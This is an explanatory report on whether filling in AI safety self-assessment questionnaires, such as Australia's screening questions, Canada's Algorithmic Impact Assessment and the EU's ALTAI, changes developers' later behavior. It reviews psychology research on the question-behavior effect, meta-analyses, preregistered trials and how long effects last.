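# Does completing safety self-assessments change AI developers' subsequent behavior?

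## What is a safety self-assessment, and why might answering one change behavior?

A safety self-assessment is a structured set of questions that an AI developer answers about its own safety practices or a system it is building. Governments put these questions to companies and to their own departments, research groups use them to compare companies, and some firms put them to their own engineers before releasing a product. The people who write the questions mostly want information, but many also hope that answering them will lead developers to act more safely. For example, they hope that a team asked whether anyone can switch its system off will make sure that someone can.

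Psychologists have a reason to take that hope seriously. Since 1980, they have found in some experiments, but not others, that asking people about a behavior changes how often they later do it. They call this the question-behavior effect. It is one kind of measurement reactivity, which is any change in people or organizations caused by measuring them. Whether a safety questionnaire has a similar effect on an AI developer is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on the questionnaire and the consequences of answering it.

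In a self-assessment, the developer answers the questions. In an external audit, someone from outside inspects records, code or staff and reaches a verdict. In a test of a model, testers give it tasks or hostile requests and record the output. A public pledge is a promise and involves no questions. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) distinguished principles such as fairness from the means of carrying them out, and among 121 such means they counted 16 algorithmic assessments and 6 checklists. A self-assessment is only as good as the respondent's judgment. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and concluded that they rely mainly on the assessor's subjective opinion.

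### Three questionnaires in use

Australia's is very short. The National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* (2026), a government form for organizations thinking of adopting AI, has seven questions, each with a yes or no answer:

1. Does the system handle personal, sensitive or confidential information?
2. Does it deal directly with users, with significant autonomy and no meaningful human oversight?
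3. Does it act autonomously at scale, or would people find it hard to keep control and intervene?
4. Does it make or support decisions about vulnerable, marginalized or underrepresented people?
5. Does it operate in a regulated area, or can it have legal effects on individuals?
6. Would harm from a wrong decision be difficult to contest, reverse or redress?
7. Does it serve many purposes, or could people easily adapt it beyond its intended use?

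An organization that answers no to all seven questions on the National AI Centre's form continues with its standard procedure. If it answers yes to any of them, the Centre recommends consulting senior leadership or a governance committee before any detailed planning, but nothing enforces this. The Centre explains on the form's web page that there are "no scores or automatic outcomes" and that the right time to answer is before anyone has written a business case, while problems are still easy to fix.

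A Canadian federal department that wants software to make or support an administrative decision about a client must complete the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (the steps the department has taken to reduce the risk), worth up to 77. The Secretariat recommends that a multidisciplinary team answer them. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, place the project on one of four impact levels: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool reduces its risk score by 15%.

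That discount can lower a project's level. A project with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III. If the department scores 62 on mitigation, the 90 points shrink to 76.5, or 45%, and the project drops to Level II. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision in a Level III system, and the department's deputy head must approve the system's operation. Neither rule applies at Level II. Departments answer the questions at the start of design and again before the system goes live, and they publish the final result. Respondents who do not know an answer are instructed to choose the option with the lowest score, which on a risk question is the option that signals the least risk.

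The European Union's list is between the other two in length, and its results are private. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, presented its *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) after a pilot with more than 350 participants. The questions fall under seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI tools for hospitals, counts 63 questions and warns that many need more than a yes or no. For instance, a designer has to justify choosing one safeguard over another and describe a fallback plan. The group's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a mixed team of designers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, procurement officers and the staff who will use the system.

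At the end, the team gets a chart of its self-assessed performance on the seven requirements and a list of recommendations, which only the team can see. The list may not include advice on low-scoring areas. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes a factory system that its own developers assessed with the tool. The system scored lower on human oversight and social well-being than on the other requirements, but the tool produced no recommendations for either.

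The largest AI companies have answered other questionnaires, including the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process, the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the survey used for the AI Safety Index.

If a Canadian department adds a human decision-maker after completing its form, the rule attached to the score may fully explain the change. The Australian and European forms have no such rule, so any change they cause must come from answering the questions or from the advice that accompanies them. Psychologists have studied what happens when people answer a question with no other intervention.

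### Sherman's experiments

The psychologist Steven Sherman published the original demonstration in 1980. He suspected that people predict their own behavior badly, and that making a prediction then shifts their behavior toward it. To separate these effects, he needed one group that predicted its behavior and later got the chance to act, and another that only got the chance to act.

Yamaguchi (2007), in *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生*, a Japanese paper on how measuring an intention can alter the behavior it is supposed to predict, describes an experiment with women in a student dormitory. An interviewer asked some of them whether they would agree, if requested, to write an essay in favor of banning male visitors, whatever their own opinion. The others were told only that such a request might come. Two weeks later, a different interviewer, posing as unconnected to the first, made the real request to both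 groups. Of the 17 women who had made a prediction, 29% had said they would write the essay, but 67% of the 21 who had made no prediction agreed to write it. The women who predicted had therefore underestimated how often people like them would normally agree. Yet when the request came, only 33% of those who had predicted and could be reached again agreed, close to the group's forecast.

A telephone experiment had the opposite result. Callers asked 46 city residents, picked from the phone book, whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if someone asked, and 48% said yes. Three days later callers made the actual request, and 31% agreed, compared with 4% in a group that had made no prediction.

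Sherman also asked people to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999) report in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* that 68% of those who had made no prediction complied, compared with 42% of those who had. In all three experiments, people predicted that they would take the more respectable course, such as helping a charity or declining an embarrassing request, and were then more likely to take it. Sherman called these errors of prediction "self-erasing" because making a wrong prediction brought people's behavior closer to it.

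The charity result is the famous one, but the comparison group in that experiment received no earlier call, so the gap between 4% and 31% could partly reflect having spoken to a caller three days before, and not the question alone. In the essay experiment, the women who made no prediction did get an earlier visit, which makes it a cleaner test of the question itself, though it was very small. Yamaguchi adds that many later researchers who used similar procedures failed to find the effect.

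Researchers who ask people to predict what they will do tend to call the effect self-prophecy, and those who ask about intentions call it the mere-measurement effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) treats both as versions of the question-behavior effect, which it defines as the impact of asking questions about a behavior, compared with not asking, on whether people later perform it.

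### The statistics, in plain words

"Compared with not asking" is the important part of that definition, because people who volunteer to fill in a questionnaire about exercise may well exercise more than other people even if the questionnaire has no effect. A *randomized comparison* avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets the question. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987) ran one in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*. On the eve of the 1984 American presidential election, they telephoned registered students and asked everyone the same two questions about polling places. They then drew a slip of paper that determined whether they ended the call or asked if the student expected to vote and, after a yes, for the most important reason. All 32 students who got the extra question said they would vote. Leaving out four students who claimed to have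 voted elsewhere, 87% of those asked voted, against 62% of those not asked.

The gap of 25 percentage points is an imprecise estimate because it comes from only 56 people. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true effect. Here the standard formula gives an interval from roughly 3 to 47 points, so the result is consistent with both a trivial effect and a huge one.

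Studies also measure different things, such as votes, gym visits or blood donations. To put the results on one scale, researchers use a *standardized effect size*, written d or SMD. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Suppose developers who answered a questionnaire ran an average of 11 safety tests per release, the others ran 10, and the standard deviation was 5. Then d is (11 − 10) / 5, or 0.2, which is small by the usual rule of thumb. Wood and colleagues found an average d of 0.24 across 116 published tests of the question-behavior effect.

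Statisticians call results *heterogeneous* when they differ by more than chance would produce. This usually means that the effect depends on who answers, what the question is about, or some other feature of the setting. Spangenberg and Greenwald pooled 11 early experiments and reported no heterogeneity, but they weighted each study by the square root of its sample size, which gives small studies an unusually large influence. With conventional weights, the same 11 results show clear heterogeneity (a chi-square of about 26 on 10 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.003), and the average effect is roughly half as large.

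Much of that difference comes from one experiment. Before a close Senate race in 1986, Greenwald and other colleagues asked voters in Seattle the prediction question. Turnout was 86.3% among those who predicted and 87.1% among those who did not. The study had 1,139 participants, nearly half the total across the 11 experiments, and was still unpublished when the 1999 review described it. Studies with positive results are published more often, so an average of published studies overstates the effect, a problem known as *publication bias*. Spangenberg and Greenwald sensibly explained the null result by saying that almost everybody was going to vote anyway, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data, when it is easy to find one that fits.

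*Preregistration* guards against this. Researchers publish their hypotheses and method of analysis before they see any data, so they cannot later choose the ones that make their results look best. The student voting experiment shows how much choice researchers can have. Greenwald and colleagues counted the students who claimed to have voted elsewhere in three ways and reported all three results. Each passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but none did with a common correction for small samples.

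### Practice, disclosure and reflection

"Behavior" is too vague a word for what an AI developer might do after answering a questionnaire. For example, a company might be building a system that decides customer complaints and pays refunds automatically, which is one of the National AI Centre's examples. Someone on the team reaches the third screening question, about keeping control and intervening, and has to admit that nobody could stop a batch of bad refunds before the money was paid.

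The engineers might add a way to halt the system and start holding every refund above $500 until a person approves it. That is a *practice change* because the company now does something differently, and an inspector could confirm it from the code and payment logs.

Or the company might add a page to its public documentation about how staff supervise refunds. The page may be accurate, and customers may welcome it, but the software hasn't changed. This is a *disclosure change*, meaning the company reports more than before or reports differently.

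The team might also talk about the problem for an hour, agree that it is worrying, and ship the system unchanged. An interviewer could find out about this *reflection*, but it would leave no trace in the code or the documents.

One questionnaire can produce all of these at once, and a study that measures only one of them provides little evidence about the others. The same caution applies to the psychology studies, which measured different outcomes. Sherman's 31% is the share of people who agreed by telephone to collect for charity, whether or not they later did so. Greenwald and colleagues used county voting records to check whether their students had voted, an outcome much closer to a practice change.

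Most of this research concerns individuals and simple acts. Wood and colleagues found that studies of the effect deal most often with health, consumer and prosocial behavior, such as going for a health check, getting a vaccination, buying a product or giving blood. The person who answers the question is also the one who acts, and the act usually takes no more than an afternoon. But teams answer the Canadian and European questionnaires, and whoever fills in the section on human oversight, perhaps a lawyer, is unlikely to be the engineer who would have to build the off switch.

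## How much does asking people about a behavior change it?

Asking people about a behavior probably changes it a little, and possibly not at all. Since 2015, reviewers have published at least five meta-analyses of this question-behavior effect, each averaging many studies' results and giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average standardized effect sizes range from 0.06 to about 0.28. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020), the newest of these meta-analyses, pooled 43 randomized trials with about 104,000 participants and reported the lowest average, 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09).

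The figure of 0.06 is the best starting point, mostly because the higher figures come from weaker studies. But even 0.06 may be too high. Six of the 43 trials had a preregistered protocol, and their average effect was −0.02.

### What an effect of 0.06 looks like

Suppose 40% of AI teams would run a particular safety test before a release even if nobody asked them about it. A team either runs the test or doesn't, so to apply an effect size here, statisticians go through the *odds*: the share who act divided by the share who don't. An effect of size d adds d × π/√3, or about 1.814 × d, to the natural logarithm of the odds. (π/√3 is the standard deviation of the logistic distribution, the bell-shaped curve that this method assumes lies behind yes-or-no choices.) For d = 0.06:

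1. At 40%, the odds are 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.6667, and their logarithm is −0.4055.
2. The questionnaire adds 0.06 × 1.814 = 0.1088, which brings the logarithm to −0.2967.
3. The new odds are e^(−0.2967) = 0.7433.
4. The share of teams that run the test is 0.7433 / 1.7433 = 0.426, or about 43%.

The average of 0.24 that Wood and colleagues found instead adds 0.24 × 1.814 = 0.4354 to the logarithm of the odds, bringing it to 0.0299. That gives odds of 1.030, or a share of about 51%. Out of every hundred teams, the questionnaire would therefore get about 3 more to run the test if the lower estimate is right, and about 11 more if the higher one is.

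The increase also depends on how many teams would run the test unprompted. If only 5% would, that share would rise to 5.5% under the lower estimate and 7.5% under the higher one. These figures assume that a team of engineers reacts to a safety form roughly as one person reacts to questions about flossing or flu shots, so they aren't a forecast.

### Why the reviews disagree

The five reviews draw on overlapping sets of experiments, so much of their disagreement comes from what the reviewers let in.

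In *The question-behavior effect*, Rodrigues, O'Brien, French and colleagues (2015) included only randomized trials with health-related outcomes, such as blood donation, drinking, exercise and flossing. Across 33 of these trials, with 37,452 participants, the average effect of questioning people, compared with not questioning them, was 0.09. Miles and colleagues, who include three of the same authors, updated the review with ten trials from a search that ran to July 2018, and the average fell to 0.06.

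Wood and colleagues included studies of any kind of behavior, but only if they were published and asked people what they intended or expected to do. Each study also had to use one of the field's names for the effect, such as "mere measurement" or "self-prophecy". This rule probably raised the average effect, because researchers who test a questionnaire as a minor part of an alcohol trial and find that it made no difference have little reason to use those names.

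Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues (2016) report the highest average in *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*. They pooled 104 published and unpublished studies with more than two million participants, and found a correlation of 0.137 (a d of about 0.28) between being questioned and acting. They required random assignment, but they counted some commitments as behavior, such as a stated intention to give to charity or a signed commitment to have a health assessment. This is a serious weakness when applying the result to AI developers, because an engineer can say that the team will add an off switch without the team adding one. It explains only part of the high average, since the correlation was still 0.116 (a d of about 0.23) for behavior that researchers observed directly.

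Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, included studies that asked almost any kind of question, including ones about past behavior and customer satisfaction, and added their own unpublished studies. The average effect across 94 tests was 0.14. It was 0.07 in the 22 tests from ordinary randomized trials and 0.20 in the 64 from non-randomized comparisons.

| Review | What the reviewers pooled | Average effect (95% interval) | Share of teams that act, if 40% would anyway |
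|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 randomized trials, health behaviors | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) | 44% |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 published tests, any behavior, questions about intentions or predictions | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) | 51% |
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 published and unpublished studies, stated intentions included | 0.28 (0.24 to 0.32) | 53% |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 published and unpublished tests, any behavior, almost any question | 0.14 (0.11 to 0.18) | 46% |
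| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomized trials, health behaviors | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) | 43% |

In a 2016 commentary, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta pointed to three differences that might explain why their estimate of 0.09 was so far below the 0.24 of Wood and colleagues. Wood and colleagues had included non-randomized studies and had not formally assessed each study's risk of bias. They had also classified blood donation as "prosocial" and some other outcomes as "risky", which left a narrower set of health behaviors with an average of 0.29.

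The commentators tested the last of these by re-sorting their own trials in the same way. The average for health behaviors rose from 0.09 to 0.14, while the averages for prosocial and risky behaviors were 0.05 and almost exactly zero. The sorting therefore accounts for some of the gap, but 0.14 is only about half of 0.29.

The two camps have reached similar estimates, despite their different headline numbers. Six of the seven researchers who reported 0.24 also co-wrote the review by Wilding and colleagues, which found 0.07 when it looked only at ordinary randomized trials. The commentators' own group found 0.09 and later 0.06. The two camps still disagreed about whether such a small effect is useful. Wood and colleagues thought that questions could be "hugely valuable in social policy and public health terms". The commentators replied that the evidence was too weak to support any policy,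 and that the effect might matter mainly as a source of error in laboratory studies of students.

The results also vary from study to study. I², the share of the variation between studies that chance cannot explain, was 54% for Miles and colleagues, 70% for Wood and colleagues and 92% for Spangenberg and colleagues. The effect depends on the wording of the question, the setting, who answers and how long afterward researchers check, so a given questionnaire may change behavior much more than average or not at all.

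### The studies nobody published

Publication bias is a particular worry here because researchers often test the effect as a side question in a study of something else, as Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta explain. For example, a team testing a counseling program can skip the opening questionnaire for some participants and see whether that makes a difference to the results. If it doesn't, the team may never report it.

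Missing studies leave a trace. Large studies should give results close to the true effect, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it. Four of the five groups of reviewers checked for this pattern and reported what they found, and in all four cases the scatter was lopsided, with too few small studies showing little or no effect. (Spangenberg and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by collecting unpublished work.)

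A method called trim and fill roughly corrects for this bias. It estimates how many studies are missing from the sparse side, adds mirror images of studies on the crowded side, and recalculates the average. Wood and colleagues added 18 mirror-image studies, which lowered their average effect from 0.24 to 0.15. Wilding and colleagues added 20, which lowered theirs from 0.14 to 0.08. Both corrected averages were still clearly above zero. Wood and colleagues called the bias modest, although correcting for it reduced their average by more than a third.

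The corrected figures are still guesses, though better ones than the uncorrected figures. Small studies can show larger effects even when no studies are missing. For example, forty students answering questions in a laboratory probably pay more attention than thousands of strangers who get a form in the mail. If that explains the larger effects, the method corrects too much. It can also correct too little, since nobody knows what the missing studies found.

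### Six preregistered trials

Looking at preregistered trials is a more direct check, because other people can notice if one never reports a result. Of the 41 studies that Rodrigues and colleagues originally collected, just one had a preregistered protocol, and it found no effect. Five of the ten studies that Miles and colleagues added had preregistered protocols.

Miles and colleagues found that the six preregistered trials, with about 59,000 participants in total, had an average effect of −0.02 (interval from −0.07 to 0.04). The other 37 trials had an average effect of 0.09 (interval from 0.05 to 0.13). Chance would rarely produce so large a difference (between-group chi-square of 9.04 on 1 degree of freedom, p ≈ 0.003). The preregistered trials included more than half of the meta-analysis's participants and showed no sign that asking questions changed behavior.

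However, Miles and colleagues also found that the effect didn't shrink in the more careful trials, which it should have done if sloppy methods had created it. They scored every trial on seven possible sources of bias, such as whether participants knew which group they were in and how the researchers handled missing data. The 22 trials with a low risk of bias averaged 0.07, and the 21 with a high risk averaged 0.03. Wilding and colleagues, who used a similar scale, also got 0.07 for their 27 low-risk tests, although their riskier ones averaged 0.20.

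This is decent evidence that poor technique did not produce the effect. It is much weaker evidence against publication bias, because a risk-of-bias score only describes how researchers ran the trials they published. Ten careful trials could together overstate the effect if another ten, equally careful, found nothing and were never published. Preregistration helps protect against this, but at most six of the 22 low-risk trials were preregistered, so most of that 0.07 comes from trials without it.

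The −0.02 should also be read cautiously because it comes from only six trials, whose results differ a good deal (I² was 72%). The six also cover a mix of behaviors. Two are about students' drinking and one is about sexual risk, and across all 43 trials questions had little effect on either (the averages were 0.03 for drinking and −0.07 for sexual behavior). The other three are about bowel screening, health checks and organ donation, which are closer to what a safety questionnaire is supposed to encourage.

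Miles and colleagues concluded that the effect is probably genuine, "albeit small and inconsistently found", but acknowledged that publication bias could have created it. The preregistered trials arguably deserve more weight than this conclusion. Sending or giving people a questionnaire probably has an average effect between zero and 0.1. In the safety test example, that is at most 4 extra teams in a hundred.

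### Two experiments with cancer screening

O'Carroll, Chambers and colleagues reported the largest of the six preregistered trials in *Anticipated regret to increase uptake of colorectal cancer screening (ARTICS)* (2015). Every two years, Scotland's bowel-screening program mails a test kit to adults aged 50 to 74, who collect stool samples at home and send them to a laboratory. Two weeks before the kit, they get a letter announcing it. The researchers tested whether enclosing a questionnaire with that letter would lead more people to return the kit.

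A trial of colorectal cancer screening randomly assigned 60,000 people to three groups. One group got the usual letter. Another got the letter and a questionnaire about how much control they felt they had over their health, how disgusting they found the test, how it would benefit them and whether they intended to complete it. The third group got the same questionnaire with two more questions, about whether they would regret not returning the test kit. ISRCTN, a public registry, listed the trial as *Anticipated Regret To Increase Colorectal cancer screening (ARTICS)* (2012) in November 2012, five months before recruitment began.

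Laboratory records showed that 57.3% of the group with the letter alone had returned a kit within six months, compared with 56.9% of the group with the basic questionnaire and 57.4% of the group with the regret questions. Miles and colleagues used the letter-only and regret-question groups, which had 39,538 people. By the standard formula, the difference between those two groups has a 95% interval from about −0.9 to +1.1 percentage points. An effect of 0.06 would have raised returns by about 2.6 points, to 59.9%, which is well outside that interval.

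But only 34% of the people who were sent a questionnaire filled it in and mailed it back. The trial measured the effect of *sending* questions, and most recipients may never have read them. If the questions affected only those who answered, the result would still be compatible with a gain of about three percentage points among them. A Canadian department must complete its assessment before launching a system, so a trial with mailed questionnaires may understate the effect of a compulsory one. However, Wood and colleagues found no clear link between the response rate and the size of the effect across 72 field tests.

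O'Carroll and colleagues found one positive result. Among people who returned the questionnaire but were less than fully determined to do the test, 84.6% of those who had answered the regret questions sent back a kit, compared with 80.4% of those who had not. This result is worth following up, but it is weak evidence because the researchers grouped people by their stated intentions. One of the regret questions opened the questionnaire, so these questions may have changed the intentions people stated and therefore who was included in the comparison.

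The idea for the trial came partly from an experiment that Tracy Sandberg and Mark Conner published in 2009, with women who were due to be invited for cervical screening. As O'Carroll and colleagues describe it, some women got no questionnaire, some got one about their attitudes and intentions, and some got the same one with two added questions about regret. Attendance was 21% without a questionnaire and 26% with either version, so the regret questions made no difference overall. The five-point rise is a d of about 0.15, well above the average in randomized trials.

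Among women in that experiment who completed and returned the questionnaire, attendance was 44% with the basic version and 65% with the regret questions, against 21% in the control group. O'Carroll and colleagues call this "a remarkable effect for so simple an intervention". But women who return a health questionnaire are probably keener on screening to begin with, so the comparison of 21% against 26% is more trustworthy. Counting only the people who respond inflates results throughout this literature. Wilding and colleagues found an average effect size of 0.42 in seven studies that counted only those who had completed the questions and 0.08 in seven that counted everybody.

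The same trap awaits anyone who compares AI companies that answered a voluntary safety questionnaire with companies that ignored it.

### A questionnaire or a reminder?

A questionnaire seemed to work for cervical screening but not for bowel screening. This may be because the tests are different, and the bowel test is more unpleasant to do at home. It may also be that a questionnaire works mainly by reminding people, and everybody in the Scottish trial had already had a reminder.

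An earlier Scottish trial, also with 60,000 people, gives this some support. According to O'Carroll and colleagues, 53.9% of people returned a kit when it arrived unannounced, and 59.0% did when a short letter came first. The letter alone therefore raised returns by about five percentage points, as much as the questionnaire had raised cervical screening. By the time O'Carroll and colleagues ran their own trial, the letter was standard practice, and adding questions to it did not raise returns further.

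Experiments with blood donors raise the same doubt. Rodrigues and colleagues compared three large trials. Only one, from 2008, found an increase in donations. Its researchers also sent reminders and thank-you notes to the people they questioned, and 82% returned the questionnaire. In the other two trials, the researchers sent no reminders, between half and two-thirds of people replied, and donations did not change. This comparison can't show whether the questions, the reminders or the thank-you notes increased donations. A later trial with lapsed donors found an average effect of 0.16 across five versions of a questionnaire, but it compared them with no contact, which is a weak control.

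In *Anticipated regret and organ donor registration*, O'Carroll, Shepherd and colleagues (2016) assigned 14,509 members of the public to four groups, gave each group a different survey, and then checked who registered as an organ donor. In their commentary, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta count this trial and the bowel-screening trial as large registered trials that found no question-behavior effect.

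The commentators end by saying they would most like to see an experiment on whether sending people a questionnaire changes their behavior more than sending them a simple prompt. For AI developers, the equivalent experiment would compare a long safety form with a two-line email asking the team to check that someone can switch the system off. If the email changes behavior as much as the form does, the form is worth using only if the information it collects is useful.

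Researchers who run medical trials take the effect seriously for a different reason, because it can distort their results. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, a set of expert recommendations, lists the question-behavior effect among the best-documented forms of measurement reactivity, alongside the extra walking people do when they wear a pedometer, and describes the changes as small. Asking repeatedly doesn't obviously make the effect larger. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, participants wore activity monitors and were repeatedly asked what they had just been doing, and their measured activity hardly changed during the study. However, the study had no comparison group that went unasked, so it could not have detected an increase that began on the first day and lasted.

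Wilding and colleagues found only two tests with participants recruited from particular workplaces. Their average effect was 0.11, with an interval from just above zero to 0.23. The questions in both tests went to individuals, whereas an AI developer's answers usually come from a team.

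## How long does the effect last?

Nobody knows how long the question-behavior effect lasts. Researchers who measure behavior on the day they ask about it find larger effects, on average, than those who wait weeks or months, which suggests the effect fades. But most of the same-day measurements took place in laboratories and most of the later ones didn't, so the setting may explain the difference instead. A few researchers have found effects a year or more after asking, and the best-documented of these is very small.

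An AI developer that answers a safety questionnaire once a year may release several models before it answers the next one, so the questionnaire's effect over the following months matters more than its immediate effect.

### The decay estimate

Wood and colleagues tested for fading with a regression. They fitted a line through their 116 tests of the effect to see whether it was smaller in studies with a longer delay between question and behavior. The delays ranged from nothing to about a year and bunched toward the short end, so they used the natural logarithm of the number of days instead of the number itself. They first added one to each delay, because zero has no logarithm. The slope was −0.05 (95% interval −0.08 to −0.03), which means:

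change in d = −0.05 × ln(days + 1)

After 30 days, for example, the predicted effect is 0.17 lower than on the day of the question (0.05 × ln(31) ≈ 0.17).

| Days since the question | ln(days + 1) | Predicted drop in d | Range, using the interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| 7 | 2.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| 30 | 3.43 | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.27 |
| 180 | 5.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
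| 365 | 5.90 | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.47 |

The predicted effect falls with the logarithm of time, so it shrinks fastest at the start. More than half of the first year's predicted drop comes in the first month, and the drop on the first day is about as large as the drop between day 180 and day 365.

Converting these drops into effects requires a starting point. The laboratory studies, nearly all of which measured behavior immediately, had an average effect of 0.38. Subtracting the drops from that leaves an effect of 0.21 after a month, 0.12 after six months and 0.08 after a year. The 0.06 that Miles and colleagues found would be the wrong starting point, because their average already includes many trials with long delays. Subtracting the one-year drop of 0.30 from it would imply that questionnaires discourage the behavior.

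The larger problem is that the regression compares different studies rather than the same people at different times. Most laboratory studies (91%) measured behavior immediately after the questions, but few field studies (4%) did. Field studies also had a smaller average effect (0.17). In one laboratory experiment, students answered questions about healthy eating and then chose a snack. In a typical field study, strangers got a form in the mail and researchers checked their behavior months later. The two kinds of study differ in many ways besides the delay. Studies with longer delays also tended to involve more difficult behaviors (a correlation of 0.59).

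Wood and colleagues tried to separate these influences in one model, but delay and setting overlapped so much that the researchers had to combine them into a single score. When the model included other factors, such as the difficulty of the behavior and whether the participants were students, that score had no detectable relationship with the size of the effect (coefficient 0.004, interval −0.11 to 0.12, p = 0.94).

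The apparent fading disappears when the analysis controls for the other factors. This makes −0.05 an unreliable basis for planning, but it doesn't show that the effect is permanent, since the interval is wide and a merged score can't isolate the effect of delay. Wood and colleagues suggested that people may need "top-up" questions to maintain a change, but that advice is based on the simpler analysis.

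The preregistered trials don't settle how long the effect lasts either. Miles and colleagues pooled six trials and found no effect, but at least five of them measured behavior three to six months after the questions, so an earlier effect may have worn off. That explanation is unlikely for the Scottish bowel-screening trial, because its researchers counted every kit that people returned within six months, which would have included any extra kits from the first few weeks.

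### Exercise and drinking

The best way to study whether the effect fades is to question some people, leave others alone, and measure both groups' behavior more than once. Wood and colleagues found only a handful of studies that measured the same behavior at different times, and the results of those studies were inconsistent. Most of the evidence for late effects comes from studies with a single follow-up.

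In a 2006 experiment, Williams, Block and Fitzsimons asked students whether they intended to exercise. Two months later, 26% of these students reported exercising, compared with 14% of those who had not answered the question. This effect (d of about 0.42) is hard to believe after two months because it is larger than the average same-day effect in a laboratory. The outcome was also self-reported, and students who had said they would exercise may have wanted to look consistent.

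Later studies give little support to an effect of that size. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which Lawrence and Ferguson asked students about six behaviors, including exercise, smoking and safe driving. After two months, students who had answered the questions reported drinking less alcohol, but the other five behaviors had not changed, and the study was not a randomized trial. Wilding and colleagues then ran a randomized trial online, in which 1,534 people reported their behavior after four weeks. Those who had answered a standard 102-item health questionnaire did not differ significantly from those who had answered questions about shopping, either in healthy behaviors such as exercise (p = 0.07) or in risky ones such as drinking (p = 0.41).

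There is more long-term evidence on drinking. *Can Simply Answering Research Questions Change Behaviour?* (McCambridge and Kypri, 2011) reviews ten trials in which researchers asked some people about their drinking and asked others few or no such questions. Five of the trials had 12-month results, all self-reported.

| Trial | People analyzed at 12 months | Who answered again in between | Measures that differed significantly at 12 months |
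|---|---|---|---|
| American university, 2006 | 131 | Both groups, at 1 and 6 months | 0 of 5 |
| Swiss emergency department, 2007 | 534 | Neither group | 0 of 6 |
| New Zealand university clinic, 2007 | 252 | Both groups, at 6 months | 4 of 7 |
| American university, 2009 | 129 | Questioned group only, at 3 and 6 months | 7 of 25 |
| Polish emergency department, 2010 | 190 | Questioned group only, at 3 months | 0 of 7 |

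The 2006 American trial is the only one in which the effect seems to have faded. Interviewers asked some students about their drinking, drug use and sexual activity over the previous 90 days. A month later, these students reported fewer drinks per week, fewer drinks per drinking day and a lower peak level of intoxication than the other students. All three differences were gone at six months.

The New Zealand trial had the opposite pattern. The participants were students whose answers to a short screening test suggested hazardous drinking, and all of them got a leaflet about alcohol. Four weeks later, half of them also spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire about their drinking over the previous two weeks and any problems it had caused. The groups did not differ significantly at six months. At 12 months, the students who had filled in the questionnaire reported drinking less (18% less,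 according to Wilding and colleagues), with fewer heavy sessions and fewer problems.

It is hard to explain why a ten-minute questionnaire would have no visible effect for six months and a clear one at twelve. The measures also overlap, because people who have fewer heavy drinking sessions usually have fewer drinks overall. The four differences are therefore closer to a single finding than to four separate ones.

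The two hospital trials, one of which was by far the largest of the five, found no effect. But McCambridge and Kypri point out that a short counseling session had no effect in those hospitals either, so it would have been surprising if the questions alone had worked.

### Blood donors after 15 months

Blood donation provides better evidence because researchers can count visits in the blood service's records instead of relying on what people remember or admit. The 2008 trial with the reminders and thank-you notes showed an increase at both 6 and 12 months, but a later trial with new donors showed no increase at either point.

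The longest follow-up, 15 months, is in *Promoting the Return of Lapsed Blood Donors* (Godin, Germain and colleagues, 2014). The study randomly divided 7,000 people in Quebec who had not given blood for two years into seven equal groups. One group got no questionnaire. The others got different versions of a six-item questionnaire in the mail, with no reminder, and about 23% returned it. The blood service kept making its usual phone calls to people in every group about upcoming blood drives.

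The plainest version asked only whether people intended to give blood in the next six months. After 6 months, 16.5% of that group had registered at a blood drive at least once, compared with 14.2% of the group that got nothing. After 15 months, the figures were 27.3% and 24.9%. Godin and colleagues put the effect of this version on the number of registrations at 0.07 after 15 months, and none of the question-only versions exceeded 0.08 at either follow-up. (These figures are lower than the average of 0.16 reported elsewhere for the same trial.)

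These figures are running totals, so the gap of 2.4 percentage points at 15 months includes the 2.3-point gap already present at 6 months. Between the two checks, another 10.8% of the questioned group and 10.7% of the group that got nothing registered for the first time in the trial. By this measure, nearly all of the gain came in the first six months.

The gain lasted, however. If the questionnaire had only led people to return sooner when they were going to return anyway, the other group would have caught up, but it had not by 15 months. A questionnaire can therefore have a lasting result even if its direct influence ends within months.

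### Asking again and again

If the effect of one questionnaire wears off, the obvious remedy is to send another. Each new round might renew the effect, or people might get used to the questions and be less affected each time, which psychologists call *habituation*. To find out which happens, researchers would need to compare people they question repeatedly with people they question once and people they never question.

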